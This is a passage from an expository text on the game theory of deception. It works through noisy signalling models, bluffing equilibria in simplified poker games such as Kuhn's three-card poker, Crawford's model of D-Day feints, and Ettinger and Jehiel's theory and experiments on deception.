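Here r measures the attacker's impatience, including the chance that the invasion will begin soon. The variance of the noise in what the defender sees is σ², and M is the rate at which the attacker can commit forces. If ψ is at least 1, he plays as he would if the future did not matter. If ψ is lower, he holds back when the defender is unsure and sends some forces to each site. At ψ = 0.5, he does this while the probability she assigns to either site is between about 36% and 64%. At ψ = 0.1, the range is about 3% to 97%. When she is more confident than that and wrong, he commits everything to the better site.

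As ψ approaches zero, the game approaches Aumann and Maschler's. In this game u is 0 at every belief, so cav u is also 0. If the attacker were perfectly patient and the defender could see his every move, he would gain nothing from his knowledge. The actual attacker gains only because noise slows the defender's learning and because he is willing to reveal a little in return for gains today.

Despite the paper's title, the attacker mostly withholds information. On balance he always favours the better site with his forces, so the defender's belief drifts towards the truth. Random noise may move that belief away from the truth for a while, but the attacker doesn't cause this by favouring the worse site.

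The informed player's advantage declines gradually. Anderson and Smith calculate that, if there is no limit on M and his opponent initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely, he collects 99% of the secret's value in about 1.5/r years. With an interest rate of 10% and no risk of discovery, that is about 15 years. They note that Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment scheme lasted roughly as long, but this is weak evidence, since the other schemes they mention lasted from a few months to 14 years.

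The attacker may also spend resources to increase the noise, for example with fake radio traffic. He has to add the same amount whichever site is better, because otherwise the amount would reveal which one is better. If he has ample forces, he spends the most on noise when the defender thinks both sites are equally likely.

Anderson and Smith's defender knows that she has an enemy, but *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models an animal that listens to a forest without knowing whether there is a predator in it. At each moment the forest may make a noise of its own, which hides the sound of any step a predator takes. If the forest is quiet, a step makes a noise that sounds just like a natural one. Each step improves the predator's chance of a successful attack, and the prey decides at each moment whether to relax or stay vigilant.

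Suppose the forest makes a natural noise half the time, and relaxing is worthwhile for the prey only if the probability of danger is at most 20%. If the prey's initial estimate is below that level, the predator can choose to move only when there is natural noise and delay its attack indefinitely. A dangerous forest then sounds like a safe one, so the prey never changes its estimate. Noor and Payró call this a Moriarty strategy, after Sherlock Holmes's enemy. The predator withholds information without sending a false signal, as Ann does with her coin tosses in the first game.

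If the prey starts out believing there is a 50% chance of danger, perfect imitation would leave it vigilant for ever. In the equilibrium that lowers its guard fastest, the predator also takes a step in 75% of the moments when the forest is quiet. The prey then hears silence 12.5% of the time in a dangerous forest, compared with 50% in a safe one. When it hears silence, its estimate of the chance of danger falls from 50% to 20%, and it relaxes. The predator allowed that silence by standing still, and the silence moved the prey's belief away from the truth, so the predator has sent a false signal even though the prey correctly anticipated its strategy.

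The predator can't step in every quiet moment. If the prey expected it to, the prey would take silence as proof that the forest was safe, and the predator could gain an advantage by standing still once and then approaching freely.

This strategy can leave a trace, because noise becomes more likely the longer it has lasted. If the prey hears a noise at the first moment, the probability it assigns to danger rises to 64%, and the predator then has to take a step in 86% of otherwise quiet moments for the next silence to be equally reassuring. The chance of noise therefore rises from 87.5% at the first moment to about 93% at the second, whereas in a safe forest it would stay at 50%. The exact pattern depends on which of the model's many equilibria is played, and the analysis assumes a perfectly patient predator and a prey that considers only the present moment.

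Noor and Payró compare the predator to a company that quietly buys up a takeover target's shares. The luxury group LVMH tried this with Hermès by buying stakes of 4.9% at a time, because French law required disclosure above 5%. According to Noor and Payró, the attempt failed because Hermès noticed that very little of its stock was trading. In their model, unusual quiet can't reveal a predator, because a predator can only make the forest noisier.

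## Bluffing in a solved card game

Noor and Payró's predator makes itself seem absent by standing still, even though the prey knows how it chooses its moves. A poker player who bets on a bad hand does the opposite, making herself seem more dangerous than she is. One psychological explanation is that players bluff to provoke mistakes. To set that explanation aside, the lecture notes *When to Hold Em* (2021) ask whether bluffing would still make sense against a computer programmed to play perfectly. A game much smaller than poker shows that it can.

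### The one-bet game

Ann (player 1) and Bob (player 2) each put one chip, the ante, into a pot. Ann then draws a hand that is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong hand beats Bob's and a weak one loses to it. Ann knows which she has, but Bob doesn't.

She can check, in which case they compare hands and the winner takes the pot, or she can bet one more chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip of his own, after which they compare hands. Ann's net winnings in chips are:

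| | Ann checks | Ann bets, Bob folds | Ann bets, Bob calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hand | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Weak hand | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Positions much like this occur in real poker. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, give an example from the last round of five-card stud, in which each player has four cards face up and one face down. One player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the other shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a straight if his hidden card is a 4 or a 9, and otherwise loses.

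Ann should always bet a strong hand. Checking wins her 1 chip, while betting wins her 1 if Bob folds and 2 if he calls.

Her weak hands are harder to play. If she never bet on them, Bob would fold whenever she bet, and she could win the pot by bluffing. If she always bet on them, he would learn nothing from her bets, so he would call every time and her bluffs would lose 2 chips each. As in matching pennies, each player has to randomise with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their options.

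When Ann bets, Bob's choice depends on q, the probability he assigns to her having a strong hand. Folding loses him his 1-chip ante. Calling loses him 2 chips if Ann's hand is strong and wins him 2 if it is weak, for an average of 2 − 4q. The two choices are equally good when 2 − 4q = −1, which gives q = 3/4.

If Ann bluffs with a share x of her weak hands, Bayes's rule gives:

q = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + x/2) = 1 ÷ (1 + x)

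For q to be 3/4, x must be 1/3. Ann therefore bluffs with one weak hand in three.

The same method gives the probability c that Bob calls. With a weak hand, Ann loses 1 if she checks. If she bets, she wins 1 when Bob folds and loses 2 when he calls, for an average of (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c. This equals −1 when c = 2/3, so Bob calls two bets in three.

In 600 hands, Ann can expect to bet on all 300 strong hands and on 100 of the 300 weak ones. Three quarters of her bets are then on strong hands, the same as the proportion of able workers among diploma holders in the hiring game. The equilibrium is partly revealing. A bet raises the probability Bob assigns to a strong hand from 1/2 to 3/4, and a check reduces it to 0 because Ann never checks a strong hand.

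Every bet on a weak hand is therefore a false signal, and Bob knows exactly how often Ann sends one. His belief still moves towards the truth on average, as in Aumann and Maschler's games. When Ann's hand is weak, the probability he assigns to a strong hand falls from 1/2 to an average of 1/4.

### What the bluffs earn

In equilibrium, Ann wins an average of 5/3 chips with a strong hand, because Bob calls two thirds of the time. She loses an average of 1 chip with a weak hand, whether she bluffs or not. She therefore wins an average of (5/3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1/3 of a chip per hand overall.

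The next table shows her average winnings if she always bets with strong hands but changes how often she bluffs:

| Share of weak hands Ann bets | Bob always folds to a bet | Bob always calls a bet | Against Bob's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob responds correctly, Ann loses her whole advantage by either never bluffing or always bluffing. If she never bluffs, Bob folds when she bets, so she wins 1 chip with each strong hand and loses 1 with each weak hand. If she always bluffs, Bob calls, so she wins 2 chips as often as she loses 2.

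The equilibrium strategy passes the announcement test. Ann could tell Bob that she bets on every strong hand and on a third of her weak ones, and she would still win an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand whether he folded, called or mixed the two. But if Bob could also tell which bets were bluffs, he would fold to the strong hands and call the weak ones, and she would lose an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand.

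She also gains nothing if Bob misunderstands her strategy. If he wrongly thought she never bluffed, he would fold to every bet, but her average would still be 1/3. To profit from his mistake, she would have to bluff more often. She could win a full chip each time by betting on every weak hand, but that strategy fails the announcement test because if Bob knew about it, he would call and her average would fall to 0.

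Ferguson and Ferguson point out that a real player may not be able to keep her cards secret, because nervousness or hesitation can give away information without her knowledge. Poker players call such signs "tells". They also note that in real poker, unlike in this game, the players are unlikely to agree on the probability of a strong hand after several rounds of betting, and Bob could infer something from his own hidden card about which cards Ann could hold.

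### Two motives for bluffing

Although the equilibrium includes bluffs, no bluff earns more than a check. When Bob calls two thirds of the time, a bluff wins 1 chip a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, so it loses 1 on average, the same as a check. Bluffing increases what Ann wins with her strong hands. If Bob knew that she never bluffed, he would fold, and each strong hand would win 1 chip. Because she does bluff, he often calls, and each strong hand wins 5/3 chips on average.

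*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) gives two motives for bluffing. A player may bluff to win with a weak hand, which works if the opponent folds. She may also bluff so that opponents will call when her hand is strong, and it helps if they sometimes catch her bluffing. The table reflects both motives. If Bob always folds, Ann wins more pots by bluffing more often. If he always calls, she loses chips when she bluffs but wins 2 with each strong hand.

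Von Neumann and Morgenstern called what poker players are trying to do "inverted signalling". Hendricks and McAfee (2006) explain in *Feints* that each type of sender wants the receiver to take it for the opposite type, so a weak player wants to look strong and a strong player wants to look weak. They contrast this with the usual signalling models in the economics of industry, where all types want to be taken for the same type. The hiring game is similar to those models, since every worker wants to look able.

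When Ann has a strong hand in the one-bet game, she wants Bob to think it is weak so that he will call. But she can't feign weakness by checking, because a check ends the hand and wins her only 1 chip. She has to bet and rely on her reputation for bluffing.

### Larger bets and second bets

Ferguson and Ferguson solve the game for any ante, bet and probability of a strong hand. With an ante of 1, a bet of b and a probability P of a strong hand, the equilibrium is:

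- Ann bets on a weak hand with probability [b ÷ (2 + b)] × [P ÷ (1 − P)]
- Bob calls with probability 2 ÷ (2 + b)

The fraction b ÷ (2 + b) compares the bet with the pot after Ann has added it. When strong and weak hands are equally likely, the solutions for several sizes of bet are:

| Bet | Ann bluffs with a weak hand | Bob calls | Bob's belief in "strong" after a bet | Value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
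| 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 6/11 | 5/6 |

Ann bluffs more often when the bet is large, because Bob then risks more by calling and needs a better chance of catching her. Each bluff changes his belief less, since he expects her to bluff often. At a bet of 10, a bluff raises his estimate of the chance that she has a strong hand only from 50% to about 55%, yet he folds five times in six.

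These results also give Ann a reason to bet as much as the rules allow. But she shouldn't save her largest bets for her best hands, because Bob could learn about her hand from the size of the bet. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished result by Cutler showing how Bob can exploit such variations in bet size without risk.

Bob's calling rate doesn't depend on how often Ann has a strong hand, as long as strong hands aren't too common. If one hand in four is strong and the bet is 1, she bluffs with one weak hand in nine. Three-quarters of her bets are again made with strong hands, and he again calls two-thirds of the time. Friedman's 1971 article *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives an example in which the bet is as large as the pot and one hand in four is strong. The player should bluff with a sixth of the weak hands, and the opponent should call half the time.

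If at least three in four of Ann's possible hands are strong and the bet is 1, she bets with every hand and Bob always folds. In this pooling equilibrium, she wins the pot with weak hands without sending a false signal, because Bob's prior probability that she has a strong hand is already high enough for him to fold.

With a second round of betting, Ann has to decide how long to keep up a bluff. If strong and weak hands are again equally likely and Ann can bet another chip after Bob calls her first bet, then by Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas she makes the first bet with three-fifths of her weak hands. If Bob calls, she bets again with only a third of those hands and gives up on the rest. Bob's probability that her hand is strong rises from 1/2 to 5/8 after the first bet and to 5/6 after the second. The second round raises the value of the game to her from 1/3 to 3/5 of a chip.

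### Bluffing without a lottery

Ann needs a random device in the one-bet game because all her weak hands are identical. With a wider range of hands, the cards can supply the randomness. Norman describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of poker in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*. The first player bets with high and low hands and checks with those in between, and the second player calls if his hand is good enough. The first player's strategy is pure, since each hand determines what she does.

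Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace the study of such games to Émile Borel's 1938 book. In the simplest version, each player receives a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The ante and the bet are both one chip. As before, if Ann checks, the players compare hands immediately. In equilibrium, Ann bets if her number is below 10 or above 70, and Bob calls if his is above 40. A quarter of her bets are bluffs, as in the one-bet game, and she wins a tenth of a chip per hand on average.

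She bluffs with her worst hands instead of her mediocre ones because she gives up less by betting them. Whether she bets on a 5 or a 30, Bob folds if he has less than 40, and otherwise he calls and wins. But if she checks, the 30 will win 30% of the time and the 5 only 5%.

Ann follows a definite rule, but her play looks random to Bob, as in Harsanyi's version of matching pennies. This kind of bluffing depends on having only one bet size. Norman shows that von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium no longer exists if the first player can choose among many sizes. In his proposed solution for that case, players with low hands bluff by using mixed strategies.

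### Kuhn's three-card poker

Ann can't pretend that a strong hand is weak in any of these games, because Bob has no chance to bet after she checks. The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave the second player that chance in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). His deck has three cards, which he numbered 1 to 3 and later writers usually call the jack, queen and king. Each player antes 1 chip and draws one card, and neither sees the third.

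Ann acts first and can check or bet 1 chip. If she bets, Bob calls or folds. If she checks, Bob can check or bet. If he also checks, the higher card wins the antes. If he bets, Ann calls or folds.

Neither player should call with the jack, which can't win, or fold the king, which can't lose. Ann should check on her first turn if she holds the queen. If she bets, Bob will fold a jack and call with a king, so she wins no extra chips when she is ahead and loses an extra one when she is behind.

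Kuhn found that Bob has only one optimal strategy. After a check, he always bets with the king, bets with the jack a third of the time and checks the queen. After a bet, he always calls with the king, calls with the queen a third of the time and folds the jack.

Ann has a whole family of optimal strategies, one for each value of a number a between 0 and 1/3:

- She bets with the jack with probability a.
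- She bets with the king with probability 3a.
- She checks the queen and, if Bob then bets, calls with probability a + 1/3.

When she has checked the king and Bob bets, she always calls.

Ann bets with the king three times as often as with the jack for the same reason that three quarters of her bets are strong in the one-bet game. When Bob holds the queen, he knows that Ann has the jack or the king. If she bets, the probability that she has the king is 3a ÷ (3a + a) = 3/4, which leaves him indifferent between calling and folding.

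Ann loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand with any of these strategies. Against Bob's strategy, a king wins her 7/6 on average, a queen loses 1/3 and a jack loses 1. These add up to −1/6, and dividing by the three cards gives −1/18. Kuhn suggests that she loses because she has to act first.

### Slow-play

A slow-play is a false signal of weakness. Ann slow-plays in Kuhn's game when she checks with the king, which Kuhn called "underbidding". If she bets with the king, Bob folds a jack but calls with a queen a third of the time. If she checks, Bob checks a queen but bluffs with a jack a third of the time, and she then calls and wins an extra chip. She wins 7/6 chips on average either way, so she is willing to mix betting and checking.

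The value of a determines how misleading the check is. Before Ann acts, a Bob who holds the jack thinks that she is equally likely to have the queen or the king. Three of her strategies have these effects:

| a | Ann bets with the jack | Ann bets with the king | Ann calls with the queen | Bob's belief in "king" after a check, if he holds the jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 1/3 | 1/2 |
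| 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | always | 2/3 | 0 |

At a = 1/6, a check by Ann lowers Bob's probability that she holds the king from 1/2 to 1/3, so checking the king is a false signal. At a = 1/3, she never checks the king, and Bob can safely infer from a check that she doesn't hold it. Because her checks now come from weaker hands, she has to call more often with the queen to stop him from bluffing too much.

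At a = 0 she checks every card, so her first action reveals nothing. A poker player might still call checking the king slow-playing, but the check doesn't change Bob's belief, so she withholds information without sending a false signal. This strategy earns her exactly as much as the ones in which she bluffs and slow-plays.

Bob cannot play optimally without bluffing. Even if Ann checks every hand, he has to bet a third of the time when he holds the jack. If Ann holds the queen, his bet raises her probability that he has the king from 1/2 to 3/4, so it is a false signal when he has the jack. If he never bluffed, she could fold the queen whenever he bet and save a chip against the king. He would then lose at least 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who played perfectly, whereas his optimal strategy wins him 1/18.

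Bob's strategy also passes the announcement test, because Ann can't reduce her average loss below 1/18 even if she knows his odds. Sobel still defines bluffs as deceptive actions that benefit the sender, while other economists deny that such play deceives anyone.

These results are sensitive to the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for other sizes, and with an ante of 1 the results are:

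| Bet | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | always bets with the king and sometimes bluffs | sometimes bluffs |
| Between 1 and 2 | checks every card at first | sometimes bluffs |
| 2 or more | checks every card at first | never bluffs |

In the one-bet game, a larger bet led to more bluffing, but here a large enough bet eliminates it, because Ann may have checked a king. If Bob bets 2 chips with the jack, Ann folds the queen and he wins 1, but she calls with the king and he loses 3. He loses 1 chip on average, the same as if he checks, and with a bet of more than 2 he does worse by bluffing. At those larger bets, Bob learns nothing from Ann's checks, he bets only when he has the king, and neither player sends a false signal.

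## The view that players in equilibrium are not deceived

Many economists would say that Ann's bluffs deceive nobody as long as Bob knows how often she bluffs. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) state this view in a footnote to *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. They define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, and they consider such beliefs incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis. They contrast this with bluffing in poker, where a player exploits an opponent's "imprecise—but not incorrect" belief.

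On this view, a belief is false if it doesn't follow by Bayes's rule from the strategy the sender actually uses. Sobel defines deception more broadly, but agrees that it can't happen in equilibrium if it means inducing such beliefs. This is true by definition, so the dispute is about whether the definition of deception is a good one.

### Imprecise but correct beliefs

When Ann bets on a weak hand in the one-bet game, Bob is in the same position as the well-informed employer in the hiring game. He is right that three quarters of her bets are on strong hands and that he can't tell which ones, so a record of her past hands would give him no reason to play differently.

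Unlike Bob, victims of fraud usually don't know the other party's strategy. A man who buys a forged painting would have kept his money if he had known how the dealer does business. Bob already knows Ann's strategy, which is why it passes the announcement test.

The definition also separates deception from bad luck. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain and the day stays dry. If it rains on three quarters of the days with that forecast, she hasn't deceived the people who carried umbrellas. The comparison is imperfect because Ann knows her hand is weak, while the forecaster doesn't know the day will be dry. But Bob knows that Ann has seen her cards and bets in her own interest, and his estimate of 3/4 already allows for this.

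Kartik and colleagues treat bluffing as a way of not disclosing private information. They overlook that Ann's bluffs move Bob's belief away from the truth, whereas her coin tosses in the first of Aumann and Maschler's games left it unchanged. Anyone who treats the two alike has to explain why that movement doesn't matter, and the best available argument concerns what happens on average.

### What Bob learns on average

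The averaging law that limited Ann in Aumann and Maschler's games applies to any receiver who knows the sender's strategy, and its proof takes one line. Let P(s) be the overall probability of signal s, which is the denominator in Bayes's rule. Weighting each posterior by the probability of its signal gives:

Σ P(s) × P(t | s) = Σ P(t) × σ(s | t) = P(t)

The first step multiplies both sides of Bayes's rule by the denominator. The second holds because the sender must send exactly one signal, so the probabilities σ(s | t) sum to 1 over all signals.

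In the one-bet game, Ann bets in two thirds of deals. Bob's probability that she has a strong hand is 3/4 after a bet and 0 after a check, so it averages 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2, which is his prior. Ann therefore can't make Bob overrate her hands on average. She can raise his estimate after a bet only by checking some weak hands, and each of those checks lowers his estimate.

An unbiased belief could still be inaccurate, so the next question is whether Ann's play makes Bob's beliefs more accurate. One standard measure of accuracy is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a person assigns to the truth. It rises by one bit when that probability doubles and falls by one bit when it halves.

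| Ann's play | Share of deals | Bob's probability for her true hand | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a strong hand | 1/2 | rises from 1/2 to 3/4 | +0.58 |
| Bets on a weak hand | 1/6 | falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | −1 |
| Checks a weak hand | 1/3 | rises from 1/2 to 1 | +1 |

Bob gains about 0.46 bits of information per deal on average, nearly half of the one bit he would gain by seeing Ann's card. In one deal in six, she moves his belief away from the truth. Even when her hand is weak, he gains a third of a bit on average, because she checks weak hands twice as often as she bluffs with them. Whatever strategy Ann uses, if Bob knows it, his average gain cannot be negative for either strong or weak hands.

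This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Ann's play as a whole misleads Bob, but it is less convincing about the single deal in six. Bob may still be misled on that deal even if he isn't misled overall, just as a cashier who gives five customers the right change can short-change the sixth.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to who profits, so Bob's gain in accuracy doesn't show that the bluffs do him no harm. If Ann never bluffed, Bob would learn one bit per deal, and if she always bet, he would learn nothing, but he could break even in both cases. Against her equilibrium strategy, he learns about half a bit per deal and loses a third of a chip on average.

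### Exaggeration that some investors see through

Kartik and colleagues needed a definition of deception because some receivers in their model are deceived. For example, a financial analyst knows what a share is worth and wants investors to value it more highly. Naive investors take the value she reports literally, while sophisticated ones understand her strategy.

Suppose one investor in four is naive, and the analyst wants the average valuation to be $1 above the truth. In equilibrium she overstates the value by $4. The naive investors believe her and overvalue the share by $4, while the others subtract $4 and value it correctly. The average valuation is then $1 too high, as she wants, so she has no reason to exaggerate more or less.

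Every figure she publishes is false, yet three quarters of her audience end up with accurate beliefs. Under Kartik and colleagues' definition, she deceives only the naive investors. That seems right, and a definition based only on whether her statement was true could not give that result.

The arithmetic works because the model sets no upper limit on a share's value. With a limit, an analyst with a very good share would run out of higher figures to publish, and investors could work out the exact value only of shares below some threshold. An analyst can also exaggerate without deceiving anybody when every investor is sophisticated, if lying has some downside for her, such as the risk of a fine.

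The number of naive investors also matters for regulation. If there were none and the analyst faced no penalty for lying, her bias would only make her advice less informative, and her bank would want to remove the bias by separating its research from its investment banking. But a bank with naive customers profits from misleading them, so it may prefer to keep the two together. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for the law to require the separation.

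### Cheap talk between enemies

An analyst and an investor have some interests in common, whereas armies at war have almost none. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models the Allied landing of 1944 as a zero-sum game. The Allies attack Calais or Normandy and the Germans defend one of them. The Allies' gains, which are also the Germans' losses, are:

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
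|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The number a is greater than 1 because a surprise attack would have been easier at Calais. In equilibrium with a = 1.4, one of Crawford's illustrative values, the Allies attack Calais with probability 5/12, the Germans defend it with probability 7/12, and the Allies gain 7/12 on average.

We can use these numbers to see why cheap talk between opponents conveys nothing. Suppose the Allies first send a free message naming one of the two places, and after a given message they attack Calais with probability p. If the Germans know p, they can choose where to defend so that the Allies gain only the smaller of 1.4p and 1 − p. That is at most about 0.58, reached only when p is 5/12. If the Allies attacked Calais 80% of the time after naming it, for example, the Germans would defend Calais and the Allies would gain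 only 0.2.

The Allies therefore have to keep the odds of each landing site the same after every message. Always lying would work no better than always telling the truth, because the Germans would read "Calais" as "Normandy".

Yet enemies do deceive each other with messages that are easy to fake. Crawford asks why the Germans let such a message influence them. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't pretend to be heading for Normandy and then attack Calais, where victory would have been more valuable.

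He finds the same pattern in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Cao Cao, fleeing after a defeat, can take an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits along the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick to drive him onto the main road, so he takes the Huarong Road and meets the ambush. Kongming's message was true, but it misled Cao Cao because he was wrong about how Kongming chooses his messages. Kartik and colleagues' definition requires this kind of error.

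### Crawford's account of D-Day

Crawford explains these cases by dropping the assumption that all players know each other's strategies. The simplest Allied commander names his true target, and the simplest German commander believes him. A slightly cleverer Allied commander expects to be believed, so he lies. A German commander who anticipates that lie assumes the opposite of the message, and a still cleverer Allied commander expects this and tells the truth. However many steps of this reasoning they take, Allied commanders either tell the truth or lie, and German commanders either believe the message or assume the opposite. These Allied commanders all expect their message to work, so they all attack Calais.

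Crawford adds sophisticated commanders on both sides, who know how common each kind of opponent is but not which kind they are facing. To see how they play, suppose that a is still 1.4 and that the commanders are divided as follows:

| Allied commanders | Share | German commanders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 20% | Believers | 45% |
| Liars | 60% | Inverters | 15% |
| Sophisticated | 20% | Sophisticated | 40% |

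A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows the sender is a liar, and defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller who will attack Calais or a sophisticated commander who will attack Normandy. He still defends Calais, because leaving it undefended would be the worse mistake.

A sophisticated Ally could name Normandy and attack Calais, but he would beat only the believers, for an average gain of 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63. If he names Calais and attacks Normandy, he wins the less valuable target but beats both the believers and the sophisticated Germans, for an average gain of 0.85. The Allies did this in 1944, and the higher average gain answers Crawford's second puzzle.

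The average results are:

| Allied commanders | Gain | German commanders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 0.21 | Believers | 1.04 |
| Liars | 0.63 | Inverters | 0.28 |
| Sophisticated | 0.85 | Sophisticated | 0.20 |

The believers suffer most, because they trust all the liars as well as the sophisticated senders. The sophisticated German also loses when the Allies land in Normandy, but he has probably not been deceived. Crawford puts "fooled" in quotation marks when he describes this case, and he states in the abstract of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* that the rational players are not fooled.

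His view fits the numbers. Only sophisticated Allies attack Normandy, so before any message the German puts the probability of an attack there at 20%. When he hears "Calais", he raises it to 50%. The lie has moved his belief towards the truth, so for him it isn't even a false signal. He leaves Normandy open because he has more to lose at Calais. A believer who hears the same lie becomes certain of an attack on Calais.

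A sophisticated Ally's best trick changes when there are more believers. If 66% of Germans were believers, 22% inverters and 12% sophisticated, a sophisticated Ally would gain 0.92 by naming Normandy and attacking Calais, compared with 0.78 by naming Calais and attacking Normandy. The sophisticated Germans would lose nothing because they would still be defending Calais. When believers are three times as common as inverters, the best trick changes at about 58% believers. Crawford thinks a lower share is more realistic.

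If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, they have to randomise against each other. Their mixing then cancels any gain they could have made from the simpler players, and every kind of Allied commander averages 0.58, as in ordinary equilibrium. Crawford suggests that populations may drift towards this point, because sophisticated players do better than the others until then. Believers could survive there, still trusting lies, because their mistakes would no longer lower their average payoff.

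In the model, a feint can succeed even when some of the people involved play rationally. The model explains 1944 less well, because nobody knows how common each kind of general was, and other assumed proportions could have produced the opposite feint. Crawford still prefers it to Hendricks and McAfee's model of costly feints, partly because dummy armies are cheap.

### How a clever player passes for a simple one

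In the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids, the kids' mother has taught them to recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. He fails both tests and so learns what they are. He then softens his voice and whitens his paw with flour, and the kids open the door. The signs are generally reliable, but the kids forget that this visitor knows which ones they are using.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a theory of deception*, use the tale to introduce a theory of how deceivers exploit such mistakes. They connect the kids' error to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to judge people by their behaviour while neglecting the situation that produced it. Their main example is a zero-sum game that two players play twice. Ann's winnings in each round are:

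| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 5 | 3 |
| Ann plays Middle | 0 | 7 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

In equilibrium, Ann plays Top with probability 7/9 and Middle with probability 2/9, while Bob plays Left with probability 4/9. Ann wins 35/9 per round on average, or about 7.8 over both rounds.

Now suppose that Ann is equally likely to be clever or simple, and Bob can't tell which. A clever Ann knows what Bob does in each round, while a simple Ann knows only that he plays Left half the time over the two rounds. The simple Ann therefore always plays Top, which wins 4 on average at those odds. Bob knows that simple opponents always play Top and that clever ones play Top and Middle equally often, but he doesn't know that clever ones always play Top first and Middle second.

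Bob begins with Left and sees Top. Using the frequencies he knows, he calculates that the probability that his opponent is simple is (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. The correct answer is 1/2, because both kinds of opponent always start with Top. He then expects Top again with probability 5/6, so he expects to lose about 3.7 by playing Right and about 4.2 by playing Left. He plays Right. If Ann is clever, she plays Middle and wins 7.

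A clever Ann therefore wins 5 + 7 = 12 over the two rounds, compared with about 7.8 in ordinary equilibrium. A simple Ann wins 8, and Bob loses 10 on average. By deceiving Bob, the clever Ann wins half a point less in the first round than the 5.5 she would have won by playing Bottom. But if she had played Bottom, Bob would have recognised her as clever and played Left again, and she could have won at most 11 in total.

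Bob's error breaks the averaging law. He sees Top in every first round and always updates to 2/3, so his posteriors don't average to his prior of 1/2. His beliefs about Ann's hand balanced out in the one-bet game, but here he always overestimates how many opponents are simple. The law is only a partial test, because a receiver could misread a strategy and still have posteriors that average to the prior.

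The clever Ann's strategy also fails the announcement test. If Bob knew what both kinds of opponent do in each round, he would play Right and then Left, and she would win only 3.

Ettinger and Jehiel agree with Kartik and colleagues that players who fully understand each other's strategies can't be deceived. But they name poker as a game in which deception is central, and suggest that the best gains come from getting opponents to think a strong hand is a bluff. By their definition, this deceives only opponents who draw a mistaken inference, as Bob does in the two-round game.

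Their example is itself a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which everyone responds as well as possible to frequencies that are true but not detailed enough. Bob could play it for years without seeing anything that contradicts the averages he relies on. His protection in the one-bet game therefore comes from his detailed knowledge of Ann's strategy, which stable play does not guarantee. Ettinger and Jehiel apply the theory to bargaining in the published version, *A Theory of Deception* (2010).

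### Whether people discount false messages

If real players understood each other's strategies, they would discount exaggeration and ignore what their enemies told them. Wang, Spezio and Camerer framed a 2010 experiment around the case of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst. According to a passage of theirs that Crawford quotes, Blodget gave no internet stock either of the two lowest ratings between 1999 and 2001. He recommended one company's shares while his bank was seeking its business, and kept the same rating as the price collapsed, even while disparaging the stock in private emails.

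Laboratory versions of this situation give the sender a reason to exaggerate but leave the two sides with some common interests. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) summarise this research as finding that senders reveal more than they would in equilibrium, perhaps because some dislike lying, and that receivers may be more credulous than the theory predicts. In these games, these departures partly justify each other, since it makes sense to trust people who are more honest than they need to be.

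In Ettinger and Jehiel's own experiment, the players had no common interests. Each pair played 20 periods. In each one, the sender saw whether a random number was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then guessed the number, choosing any figure between 0 and 1, and afterwards learned whether the message had been true. Receivers scored more the closer their guess was to the number, while human senders scored more the further away it was. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

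One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. Receivers knew this, and knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, since the rules required them to lie in 9, 10 or 11 of the periods. Receivers did not know how the human senders earned their money. The basic version was played 300 times, mostly by students in Paris.

The obvious trick is to tell the truth for four periods, like the computer, and lie in the fifth. In equilibrium, only about 15% of human senders use it. If the senders using it outnumbered the computers, a receiver who had seen four true messages should expect a lie, and senders would do better to tell the truth. In the experiment, 27.5% of human senders used the trick. They made up 22% of all senders, while computers made up 20%.

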